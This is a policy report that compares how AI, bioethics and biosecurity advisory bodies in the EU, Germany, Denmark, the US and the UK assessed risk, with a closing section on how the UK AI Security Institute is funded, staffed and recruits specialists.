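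### The EU expert group and the missing section

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines within nine months. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and campaign groups, who met nine times before finishing the guidelines. They had to make decisions by consensus where possible.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (December 2018) included one paragraph and four footnotes on "potential longer-term concerns". Its three examples were AI with conscious experience, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. The draft warned in a footnote that a self-improving AGI might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. It described such scenarios as speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but recommended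 investing in research to reduce the uncertainty because the harm could be very great.

That is sound reasoning about a risk with a low probability and huge potential harm, but it contains no estimate of either. The members admitted that they could not agree on the paragraph and asked the public for comments. The group received more than 500 responses to the draft, and the respondents were as divided on this subject as the members.

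The final version, published in April 2019, still called for regular reassessment of long-term concerns. But it moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in.

In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had helped write the section on long-term risks, called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though also the best in the world on the subject. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on text that the group did not use, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that he was also disappointed.

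Metzinger's better-known complaint was about red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, had drawn up a list that included autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines". By Klöver and Fanta's count, companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the 52 seats, while only four members were experts in ethics. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reports that a leaked draft had red lines, but the version published in December already called them "critical concerns".

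The evidence suggests that industry was not also to blame for the loss of the long-term section. Dignum and Floridi were both academics, and Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting, and that the two sides often did not match the split between industry and everyone else.

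Smuha also defended the process, saying that no faction could impose its view, every member signed the text, and none used the right to publish a dissent. Critics had accused the group of offering ethics as a substitute for law. She replied that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and that the group's next report recommended considering binding rules. Floridi argued in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* that more than 70 competing sets of AI principles had let companies pick whichever suited them, and that Europe now had an authoritative standard. His article did not discuss the long-term risks.

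It was arguably reasonable to leave them out, because the guidelines were for people building and using AI systems in 2019, and a company making recruitment software could do little about superintelligence. But the group was also the EU's main source of expert advice on AI, and it did not pass the question to anyone who would work on it.

The expert group also included people who took extreme risks seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was a member, and two of the centre's researchers advised the group, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*. But the group had no staff who could study the disagreement. OTA's analysts did not know what kind of housing stood near Soviet refineries, so they calculated the deaths for each possibility. A similar team could have set out what would have to be true for AGI to be dangerous,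 and what evidence would show it coming. The expert group could only argue, and under a consensus rule a risk that half the members find unrealistic tends to end up in a footnote.

### Germany's five levels

Germany's Data Ethics Commission had 16 members and delivered its opinion in October 2019. The opinion covered all algorithmic systems, including AI. Its main idea was a "criticality pyramid" that set stricter rules for systems with more potential for harm, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. The EU's AI Act later used a similar scale.

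| German proposal (2019) | Closest tier in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Level 1, negligible potential for harm: no special rules | Minimal risk: no new duties |
| Level 2, some potential: transparency duties, risk assessments and checks after launch | Limited risk: mainly a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Level 3, regular or significant potential: possible approval before launch | High risk: checks before sale, risk management and human oversight |
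| Level 4, serious potential: possible continuous monitoring by regulators through a live connection | No separate tier |
| Level 5, untenable potential: full or partial ban | Unacceptable risk: ban |

The commission's scheme and the AI Act are most alike in how they treat the lowest and highest risks. According to IRDT (2021), a set of slides on the commission's work from a law and technology institute in Trier, most algorithmic systems would have needed no regulation under the scheme, while those with an unacceptable potential for harm would have been banned. The AI Act does much the same, and its bans include social scoring, which Metzinger had wanted to make a red line.

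It is harder to establish how much of this came from Germany. The European Commission described the five-level proposal in its February 2020 white paper on AI, so its officials knew about it. But the white paper proposed only two classes, high-risk and everything else. The four tiers appeared in the draft law a year later. Regulators in other fields had also long matched rules to risk. The German commission probably helped make a graded scale the obvious choice but did not determine what went into each tier.

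The Act also departs from the idea behind the pyramid. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports regulating by risk but argues that important parts of the Act fail to do so. A system's risk tier is only as reliable as the estimate of harm behind it, and the German commission had proposed tiers without a way to make those estimates.

The pyramid is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk because it ranks systems by what people use them for. Someone might use the same language model to plan a menu and to ask about growing a virus, so the model has no single place on the scale. The EU eventually wrote separate rules for such models. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that the four tiers apply only to AI systems and that general-purpose models have their own requirements. The Act deals with catastrophic risk through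 those requirements, which the EU AI Office enforces.

### Denmark's council and generative AI

Both of those bodies finished their work before ChatGPT appeared. Denmark's Data Ethics Council is still operating, so it has had the chance to respond to far more capable models. Its work since the start of 2025 has mostly concerned AI in public services.

In February 2025 the council presented a project on generative AI in public authorities to the Danish parliament. Its slides, Dataetisk Råd's *Generativ AI og offentlige myndigheder* (2025), describe officials using these tools to search for information, draft letters, summarise documents and assess the facts of a case. The problems they list include invented facts, bias, deepfakes, misinformation and environmental damage. The council's full report concentrates on errors. It examines how well existing methods catch them, how much human checkers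 can help, and how much checking is ethically necessary. The last question is about risk acceptance, and it is a sensible one for an ethics council to consider.

Dataetisk Råd also proposed a public register of every generative AI system that Danish authorities use. In its policy brief, the council wanted each entry to include the system's purpose, technical specifications and any fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task). In spring 2025 it ran another project, on responsible AI in health and welfare, which it later drew on when advising the ministry for older people on a law about AI in elderly care.

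These are useful contributions to the use of AI in a welfare state, but they do not address whether a new model could escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon. A register of the systems that authorities use would not reveal either risk.

### What each body was equipped to judge

| Body | Who did the analysis | What it could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Its own analysts, with contractors and outside reviewers | The size of a catastrophic risk, where others had already gathered data |
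| EU High-Level Expert Group | Its 52 members | Which principles a divided group could agree on |
| German Data Ethics Commission | Its 16 members | How strict the rules should be for a given level of harm |
| Danish Data Ethics Council | Its members, through projects and consultation responses | Which errors and safeguards matter in public services |

OTA shows that a generalist body can assess catastrophic risk, so the UK Centre's broad remit does not explain why it cannot. A body needs permanent analysts whose job is to produce an answer, and a right to see the evidence. OTA had both, and it never had to agree with its critics in Congress before publishing a figure.

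But OTA's success depended on data that already existed. The US government had spent decades exploding nuclear weapons and measuring the results, so a team without a laboratory could work from the records. OTA could not produce an estimate for the terrorist bomb because there were no relevant measurements. Frontier AI is closer to the terrorist bomb case, because each new model can do things that nobody has yet measured. An OTA for AI could subpoena a developer's test results and analyze them, but under its 1972 law it would have to pay someone else to run a new test.

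## What does the record of bioethics commissions show?

For most of the time from 1974 to 2017, the US had a national commission on bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Capron (2017) counts seven such bodies in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*. The table omits the one that investigated the government's Cold War radiation experiments and adds an earlier board that advised the health department.

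| Body | Creator and subject | Main result | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1974–78 | Congress; research on people | The Belmont Report | Finished its task |
| Ethics Advisory Board, 1978–80 | Health department; its own research programmes | A 1979 report on research into in vitro fertilisation (IVF) | The department let it lapse |
| President's Commission, 1980–83 | Congress; medicine and research generally | Reports on defining death and on end-of-life care | Its term expired |
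| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–90 | Congress; medicine and research generally | None | Legislators could not agree on how to fill a vacancy |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1996–2001 | President Clinton; bioethics generally | Reports on cloning and stem cells | Its charter expired |
| President's Council on Bioethics, 2001–09 | President George W. Bush; advances in biomedicine | Reports on cloning and human enhancement | The Obama administration dissolved it |
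| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2009–17 | President Obama; bioethics generally | Reports on synthetic biology, neuroscience and Ebola | Ended with his presidency |

None of these bodies lasted more than eight years. France has had a single national ethics committee since 1983, and successive presidents have appointed new members to it.

No American president has replaced the last commission. Wolf, Charo and colleagues asked the Biden administration to do so in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, which listed AI in medicine among the subjects no commission had examined. The second Trump administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused advisory committees, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House called them redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. The Daily Herald reported that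 they included the health secretary's committee on protecting people in research. That committee was the closest thing left to a successor to the 1974 commission.

### How the Belmont Report became binding

In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that for 40 years the US Public Health Service had observed poor Black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating them. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created the National Commission. It had five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and a social worker, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995).

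The commission's Belmont Report set out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires researchers to get informed consent. Beneficence requires them to weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefits. Justice requires them to choose participants fairly, so that the poor do not carry the risks of research that mainly helps others.

These principles became binding in four steps:

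1. The 1974 act required the health secretary to publish the commission's recommendations, and then either act on them or explain publicly why not.
2. In 1981 the health department rewrote its regulations to follow the commission's work. The Food and Drug Administration issued similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.
3. That year the President's Commission recommended that every federal agency adopt the same rules. The agencies took a decade to agree on what became the Common Rule.
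4. Universities and hospitals that wanted federal money for such research had to promise to follow the rules. A review board at each institution had to approve a study before it began.

The government could also enforce the rules. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.

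*What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017) rates the National Commission highly for both its scholarship and its practical effect. But the commission wrote principles and left local review boards to apply them to individual studies, so it did not have to estimate the risk of any particular experiment. This is one reason its report has aged so well, since a principle like informed consent still applies when a new drug appears. Congress had also done part of the work in advance, because the 1974 act already relied on review boards.

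The same commission did much worse when it tried to look ahead. Congress had asked it to study the effects of advances in biomedical research, and it gave most of the work to a contractor. Brian and Cook-Deegan describe the resulting 568-page report as "barely coherent", though they credit it with the correct prediction that biology would raise hard questions about managing powerful technologies.

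A legal duty to respond did not guarantee results. The President's Commission could send a recommendation to any federal agency, which then had 60 days to publish it and another 180 to accept it or give reasons for refusing. Capron, who was the commission's executive director, thought this power was weaker than it looked. Only Congress could punish an agency for ignoring the deadline, and once the commission had closed, nobody was left to press agencies for replies. The commission reported in 1982 on compensation for people injured in research, and federal agencies had still not acted when Capron wrote 35 years later.

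### Synthetic biology and "prudent vigilance"

In May 2010 the biologist J. Craig Venter and his colleagues announced that they had made a bacterium with a synthetic genome. They had built the genome from laboratory chemicals, copying the DNA sequence of a natural species with small changes, and put it into a cell of a related species. President Obama immediately asked his new Presidential Commission to report within six months on the benefits and dangers of synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems.

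The political philosopher Amy Gutmann chaired the 13-member commission. It held public meetings in three cities, heard from scientists, ethicists and critics, and delivered its report, *New Directions*, in December 2010. The report made 18 recommendations, on subjects from risk assessment to ethics education, according to *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012). They included an inventory of government-funded research, a check for gaps in the rules on releasing engineered organisms, and a fact-checking service for exaggerated claims about the field.

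The commission's central idea was "prudent vigilance". It thought synthetic biology was at an early stage and posed little immediate danger, so the government needed no new agency or moratorium. It said officials should keep assessing the risks and benefits as the science developed, and tighten the rules if they found a reason to.

More than 50 environmental, religious and public interest groups rejected this. They wanted a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until governments had studied the risks and written specific rules. They also distrusted "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an engineered organism if it escapes, because nobody had shown that they worked reliably outside a laboratory.

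The two sides disagreed mostly about the burden of proof. The commission saw no evidence of serious danger and concluded that work could continue under supervision, but its critics thought the work should stop because they saw no evidence that it was safe. Testing how often suicide genes fail would have helped to settle part of the argument, but the commission had only six months and no laboratory.

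Prudent vigilance also depends on continued monitoring. In February 2012 the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, launched an online scorecard to track the 18 recommendations. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card* reported that none was complete and seven had led to no federal activity. Several had an 18-month deadline, which passed that June. In July the scorecard showed that agencies had begun to respond but had not fully addressed any recommendation, according to Medical Xpress' *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012).

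The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for tighter regulation, called the results embarrassing. That is a little harsh, because some of the recommendations asked for open-ended work. But the inventory of research was a simple administrative job, and the scorecard found no activity on it in the president's executive office, although the president had asked for the report.

This outcome was fairly typical. In *A Broader Bioethics*, Schwartz (2017) finds a strong case that national commissions gave independent advice, but says governments quite often ignored or rejected it.

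### The biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on research that could be useful but could also be misused to cause harm. The board can have up to 25 voting members, from fields such as virology, public health and biodefence. They know far more about pathogens than a bioethics commission does, but they work in much the same way, by reading and discussing evidence at occasional meetings.

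The board's hardest case came in the autumn of 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

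The board changed its advice within about three months:

- In December 2011 it announced its unanimous advice that the journals should publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.
- In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which eventually lasted about a year.
- In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full.
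- At the end of March the board met again, read revised versions of the papers and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's.

Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The board reversed its position partly because the risk looked smaller after Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Members also heard that the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild. In addition, officials had not found a workable way to share the missing details with legitimate researchers while keeping them from everyone else, so partial publication would have had greater drawbacks than the board had assumed in December.

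Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained to NIH afterwards that it had arranged the second meeting to favour publication. Whether or not it did, NIH had a conflict of interest, because it had paid for the experiments and ran the board judging them.

The board's members could understand the papers without relying on the researchers' summary. They asked how much the details would help someone trying to make a dangerous virus, which was roughly the right question. But the board never published a probability or a range. Eighteen well-informed people read the same evidence about Fouchier's paper, and a third of them disagreed with the majority. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since 2012, which fits the majority's view but would also be the most likely outcome if the chance of disaster were 1% a year.

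The board was also involved very late. When it saw the manuscripts, the viruses were already in laboratory freezers, and it could influence only what the journals printed.

### What happened to the board

After November 2012, the biosecurity board held no listed meeting for nearly two years. In July 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, NIH emailed some members to say that their replacements had been chosen. Begley and Morgan (2014) quote Fred Upton, chairman of the House committee investigating the lapses, who asked why the panel had not met in years and why the government was now dismissing nearly half of its experts. NIH replied that committees routinely rotated their members.

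In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make flu and two dangerous coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The board advised on what should replace the pause. Although it was a specialist body, it relied on a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which NIH hired to estimate the risks and benefits. Gryphon could say more about how an altered virus compared with a natural one than about the absolute chance of an accident, because there was little good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

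In 2016 the board proposed extra oversight for "gain-of-function research of concern". The term covered the small share of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The health department adopted a review process in December 2017, and funding resumed. In 2023 the board recommended widening that process and ending its blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024.

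In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace that policy, and in June NIH suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the new version was ready. Britschgi (2025) reported that by September the administration had missed its deadlines and biosafety advocates feared it was backing away from its promises. The new policy appeared in the summer of 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules worried that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion.

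The biosecurity board seems to have had little part in this. In September 2026 its web page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, listed only five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. The charter on the page, dated April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The charter listed the board's running costs as about $147,000 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

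The page also gives the board's current assignment, which is to recommend ways to limit the risk that AI models and biological datasets could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including ways to test the models. This is close to the problem of the novice and the pathogen. It was a sensible thing to ask biosecurity experts in 2024, but the page lists no report on it.

The board's decline is striking because federal law requires it to exist. A statute can preserve a body's legal existence, but it can't make a minister fill the seats or call a meeting. It also doesn't necessarily protect members from dismissal. On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which Congress founded in 1950 and which oversees the National Science Foundation, a leading funder of basic science. They received no explanation, according to Scientific American's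 *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

The GAO has also pointed out that nobody was assessing the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones. It had long recommended that a single federal body do this, but by December 2025 the government had not created one. Reviewers were therefore judging experiments one at a time, which can miss a rise in the total risk. Testing each new AI model only against the previous one can miss such a rise too.

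### A committee that could change its mind

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is a more encouraging case. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that they might create a new disease. In 1974 they called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss safety rules. The NIH committee turned the results into guidelines, published in 1976.

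The rules began strict, but the committee relaxed many of them within a few years in response to experimental evidence. NIH scientists ran one of the key tests themselves in a maximum-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria to see whether the infection would spread. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

NIH had a way to measure the hazard and a standing committee that could change the rules when the measurements changed, while the presidential commission on synthetic biology had neither. But NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it was promoting the same research it was regulating.

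The committee's membership broadened. By 1995 it had 24 members, including lawyers and political scientists, and its chairman was an ethicist. It also learned from a generalist body, the President's Commission. After religious leaders complained to President Carter, the commission wrote *Splicing Life*, a report on the genetic engineering of human beings published in 1982. The committee was already seven years old by then, although Brian and Cook‐Deegan describe the report as the basis for it. The report more plausibly shaped the committee's next task, reviewing proposals for human gene therapy, for which the committee issued guidance in 1985.

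NIH took away the committee's power to approve gene therapy trials in the 1990s. In 2019 it ended the committee's reviews of individual trials, on the grounds that the field had matured and other regulators were already doing the job. It then renamed the committee and broadened its remit to cover emerging technologies.

The guidelines are still in force, although the committee no longer has its original role. Institutions that receive NIH support for this kind of research must follow them as a condition of their grants (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, nearly 50 years after the original version, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards.

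### Warnock and the fertility authority

Britain combined the two kinds of expertise more successfully. The first baby conceived through IVF was born in England in 1978, and by the early 1980s scientists could study human embryos in the laboratory with no law governing their work. In 1982 the government asked a committee of 16 people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend a policy. The members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a leading embryologist, Anne McLaren.

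In 1984 the Warnock Committee recommended that the law allow research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and make it a crime to go further. Around the fifteenth day an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future structure, and after this it can no longer split into twins. These facts made the date defensible, but they couldn't prove that research was acceptable on day 13 and wrong on day 15. Warnock thought society needed a clear limit that everyone could check, even if reasonable people would have put it somewhere else.

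Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research. The report included their dissents, and the majority's recommendations went ahead. The EU's expert group on AI, by contrast, sought consensus and moved its disagreement about extreme risks into a footnote.

The committee also proposed a statutory body to license clinics and research projects. Parliament took six years to agree. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early Commons vote but ran out of time, and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body to show that they could accept limits. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991.

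The authority can inspect laboratories and refuse or withdraw licences. It covers both private and public clinics, and it gets most of its money from licence fees. Its chair must come from outside medicine and embryo research, but its members include specialists, and it consults others when it needs them.

In a later decision, scientists estimated the risk of a new treatment and elected politicians decided whether to accept it, while the authority kept both groups informed and had to approve each case. In the 2010s doctors wanted to use part of a donor's egg to prevent mothers from passing on mitochondrial diseases, inherited disorders that can kill children. At the authority's request, a panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence four times between 2011 and 2016. The authority also consulted the public, and a separate ethics council studied the moral questions. Parliament voted to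 allow the treatment in 2015, and the authority licensed the first clinic in 2017. In July 2025 the doctors reported that eight babies had been born.

The legal foundation helped the authority survive. In 2010 a new government planned to close it and give its work to other regulators. To do this, ministers needed Parliament's approval and had to consult the public, and in 2013 they dropped the plan. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had no such protection, and ministers closed its board without an announcement.

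The US reached a similar moral conclusion earlier than Britain but got a worse result. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board concluded that IVF research could be acceptable, with the same 14-day limit. The federal health department let the board lapse the next year, but its rules still required the board's approval before it could fund such research. It funded none for more than a decade, while private clinics carried on without equivalent national oversight. Britain did better mostly because it followed its ethical advice by creating a permanent organisation to apply the limit.

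### What carries over to AI

The Warnock approach needs a limit that inspectors can check, such as the number of days since fertilisation. Nobody can measure so directly how much an AI model would help a terrorist. A generalist committee could say that developers must not release a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, but specialists would have to turn "substantial" into a test, and their choice of test would largely determine what the rule prohibited. Ethicists and engineers would therefore have to work on the test together and revise it as models and testing methods changed.

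Speed is a bigger problem. These are the gaps between some of the most influential reports and the rules that followed:

| Advice | Government action | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report, 1978 | Health department regulations, 1981; Common Rule, 1991 | 3 and 13 years |
| Warnock report, 1984 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1990 | 6 years |
| Biosecurity board's report, May 2016 | Health department review process, December 2017 | 19 months |
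| Biosecurity board's report, March 2023 | White House policy, May 2024 | 14 months |

Britain could wait six years because embryo research changed slowly. Until 2016, nobody had come close to keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. Even the quickest case in the table took more than a year, by which time an AI developer may have released several new models. General principles can remain useful despite that delay, as the Belmont Report's did. A list of dangerous capabilities or a particular test would probably become outdated, so a specialist body would need the authority to update them without waiting for new legislation.

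Public funding was the other great advantage in biology. NIH could make safety rules a condition of its grants, and in 2025 it could suspend research by withholding funds. Companies pay for most frontier AI, so a government can't stop a training run by cancelling a grant. Even in biology, grant conditions don't cover all research. Venter's synthetic bacterium, which prompted the 2010 report, was largely privately funded.

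British fertility law avoids that gap by making unlicensed work a crime whoever pays for it. A licensing law for frontier AI could do the same for companies within a country's borders. It would work less well against copying, because anyone with suitable computers can run a model once its developer has published the files, whereas a fertility clinic needs trained staff and premises that inspectors can visit.

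The bird flu case applies most directly to AI, because the board saw the research after the dangerous part was done. A government body that first tests an AI model a few weeks before its release is in a similar position. By then the developer has spent the money, employees may be using the model inside the company, and thieves may be able to steal it. The recombinant DNA scientists paused first and wrote their rules before most of the experiments took place, but they were a group small enough to meet in one conference centre, and they worked largely on public grants.

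## How did the UK bring AI specialists into government and keep them?

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, and ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched its successor, the AI Safety Institute. Three years later the institute employs the kind of engineers that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never had, and many of them could earn several times as much at the companies whose models they test.

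A 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind more likely turned an existing government project towards extreme risks than started a new one. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the company heads saying that the pace of development surprised even them. But the government had announced the taskforce's funding a month earlier, and the first plan was partly to build up Britain's own AI industry.

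### Which budget figure is right?

Officials and journalists have published several figures for the institute's money, and they look incompatible until the periods are lined up.

| Figure | When it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Starting money for the taskforce |
| £66 million a year | Before September 2026 | One financial year of the institute's funding |
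| £360 million | May 2026 | Government backing, with no period given |
| £240 million | July 2026 | Four years, from April 2026 to March 2030 |
| £120 million extra | October 2026 | New money, with no period given |

The £240 million is the best official figure for the coming years. It is from the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which ran the institute until July 2026. The report includes it in a four-year research budget, so it averages £60 million a year, about 13 times what the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had in 2021.

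The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year on its website. The page lists Adam Beaumont as interim director, so it predates his successor, who took over in 2026. Four years at that rate would cost £264 million, so the July figure looks like a small cut, unless the research budget excludes some running costs.

The £360 million figure comes from The New York Times. If it includes the £240 million, the remaining £120 million would be a plausible total for the institute's first years, though this split is a calculation rather than an official breakdown.

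In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a Budget package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented as a way to spread the benefits of AI and protect the country from its threats. Adding it to the £240 million also gives £360 million, but the newspaper had printed its £360 million figure five months before this pledge. If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

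### How many specialists came, and how many left?

The government counted just over 30 technical staff in London in May 2024. DSIT reported more than 100 in its account of the year to March 2026, so the technical team had roughly tripled in two years.

The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff in total, including people who work on policy, operations and national security, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. A month earlier, the New York Times had reported "roughly 100 employees", which probably included only technical staff.

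There is no public figure for how many staff have left, and it cannot be worked out from the growth in headcount. A team that grows from 30 people to 100 may have hired 70 and lost nobody, or hired 110 and lost 40. The difference matters for a body that is meant to retain its expertise.

The AI Security Institute's leadership changed a lot in 2026. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains at the institute as vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

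Beaumont, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had joined only in 2025. The June advert sought a permanent director to lead the institute jointly with a chief research officer. By September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee was addressing Henry de Zoete as director. In October the institute was also inviting interest in the post of research director. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published at the end of November, describes both men as directors. Few of the people running the institute at the start of the year had the same job at the end of it, though this doesn't prove that the researchers below them were leaving.

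### Hiring outside the normal rules

Civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition, and the institute used this process for its first specialist posts. In January 2024 WiredGov carried adverts for people to lead the institute's work on loss of control and on safeguards, and applicants had to use the Civil Service Jobs website.

That was too slow for this labour market. Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that leading AI researchers expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. The Commission regulates civil service hiring, and a 2010 law lets it exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the service justify it. The institute approached it in 2024, and they settled on this procedure:

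1. The science department made a business case. It argued that the work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.
2. The Commission approved a class of jobs in advance, so the institute did not need permission for each person.
3. Candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. The institute reported its appointments, and the Commission checked that they met the conditions.
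5. Once the Commission trusted the process, it let the department make more appointments this way.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whose appointments the institute reported between April and October 2025. All were at the pay or grade of a civil service director or above. Some had management jobs, such as head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended), but several were software and research engineers, even though a civil servant ordinarily has to manage a large team to reach that level. The list leaves out confidential names and everyone on lower pay, so the scheme probably brought in more than 15 people.

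All 15 appointments were temporary, with terms of 24 months. The first will end in about spring 2027, and the government will then need another legal basis to keep those people.

None of the 15 was a secondee, meaning someone on loan from another employer. Other public bodies on the same list relied on secondees. The competition regulator borrowed lawyers from private firms for five to eight months, and the Foreign Office borrowed professors. The institute has staff who came from the intelligence agencies, and its parent department ran exchange schemes for outside experts, but the institute seems to have hired people at this level outright. That is better for its independence, because a researcher on loan from an AI company would still have an employer with an interest in the test results.

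Without open competition, people in a small field where many know each other could easily end up hiring their friends, which is why the interviews and published lists matter. The Civil Service Commission is describing its own success, and it gives no figures for how long the institute took to hire anyone. It was presumably satisfied with the approach, since it has since extended it to other organisations.

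### A good salary for a civil servant

The institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times. That is high for the civil service. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was offering up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across government (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). A researcher at the institute could earn within £18,000 of that without managing anyone.

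The institute's special pay made working in government affordable for specialists, but its top rate is low for the AI industry. Many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from companies, and a package of $2 million would be about ten times that rate.

Hogarth's case is the most extreme. After taking the job, he sold his early investment in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. He told the newspaper that the choice had been expensive but right.

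Stories of researchers taking a pay cut to join the institute come from those who accepted. Nobody has counted those who declined because of the salary, so the staff's willingness to earn less may not be typical of the field.

Some specialists call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Regular turnover helps in a field that changes this quickly, because new arrivals know how AI companies currently work. It also means some testers may be hoping for a job at a company they are testing. No published evidence shows that this has led anyone to soften a result, but it is a reason to want figures on where staff go next.

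### The support of three prime ministers

Unlike the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the institute has so far kept its political support under prime ministers from two parties. Sunak created it, and Keir Starmer's government kept the team when it changed the institute's name and emphasis in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, explained the changes in a letter to a Commons committee. Starmer also had one of the institute's leaders as his AI adviser.

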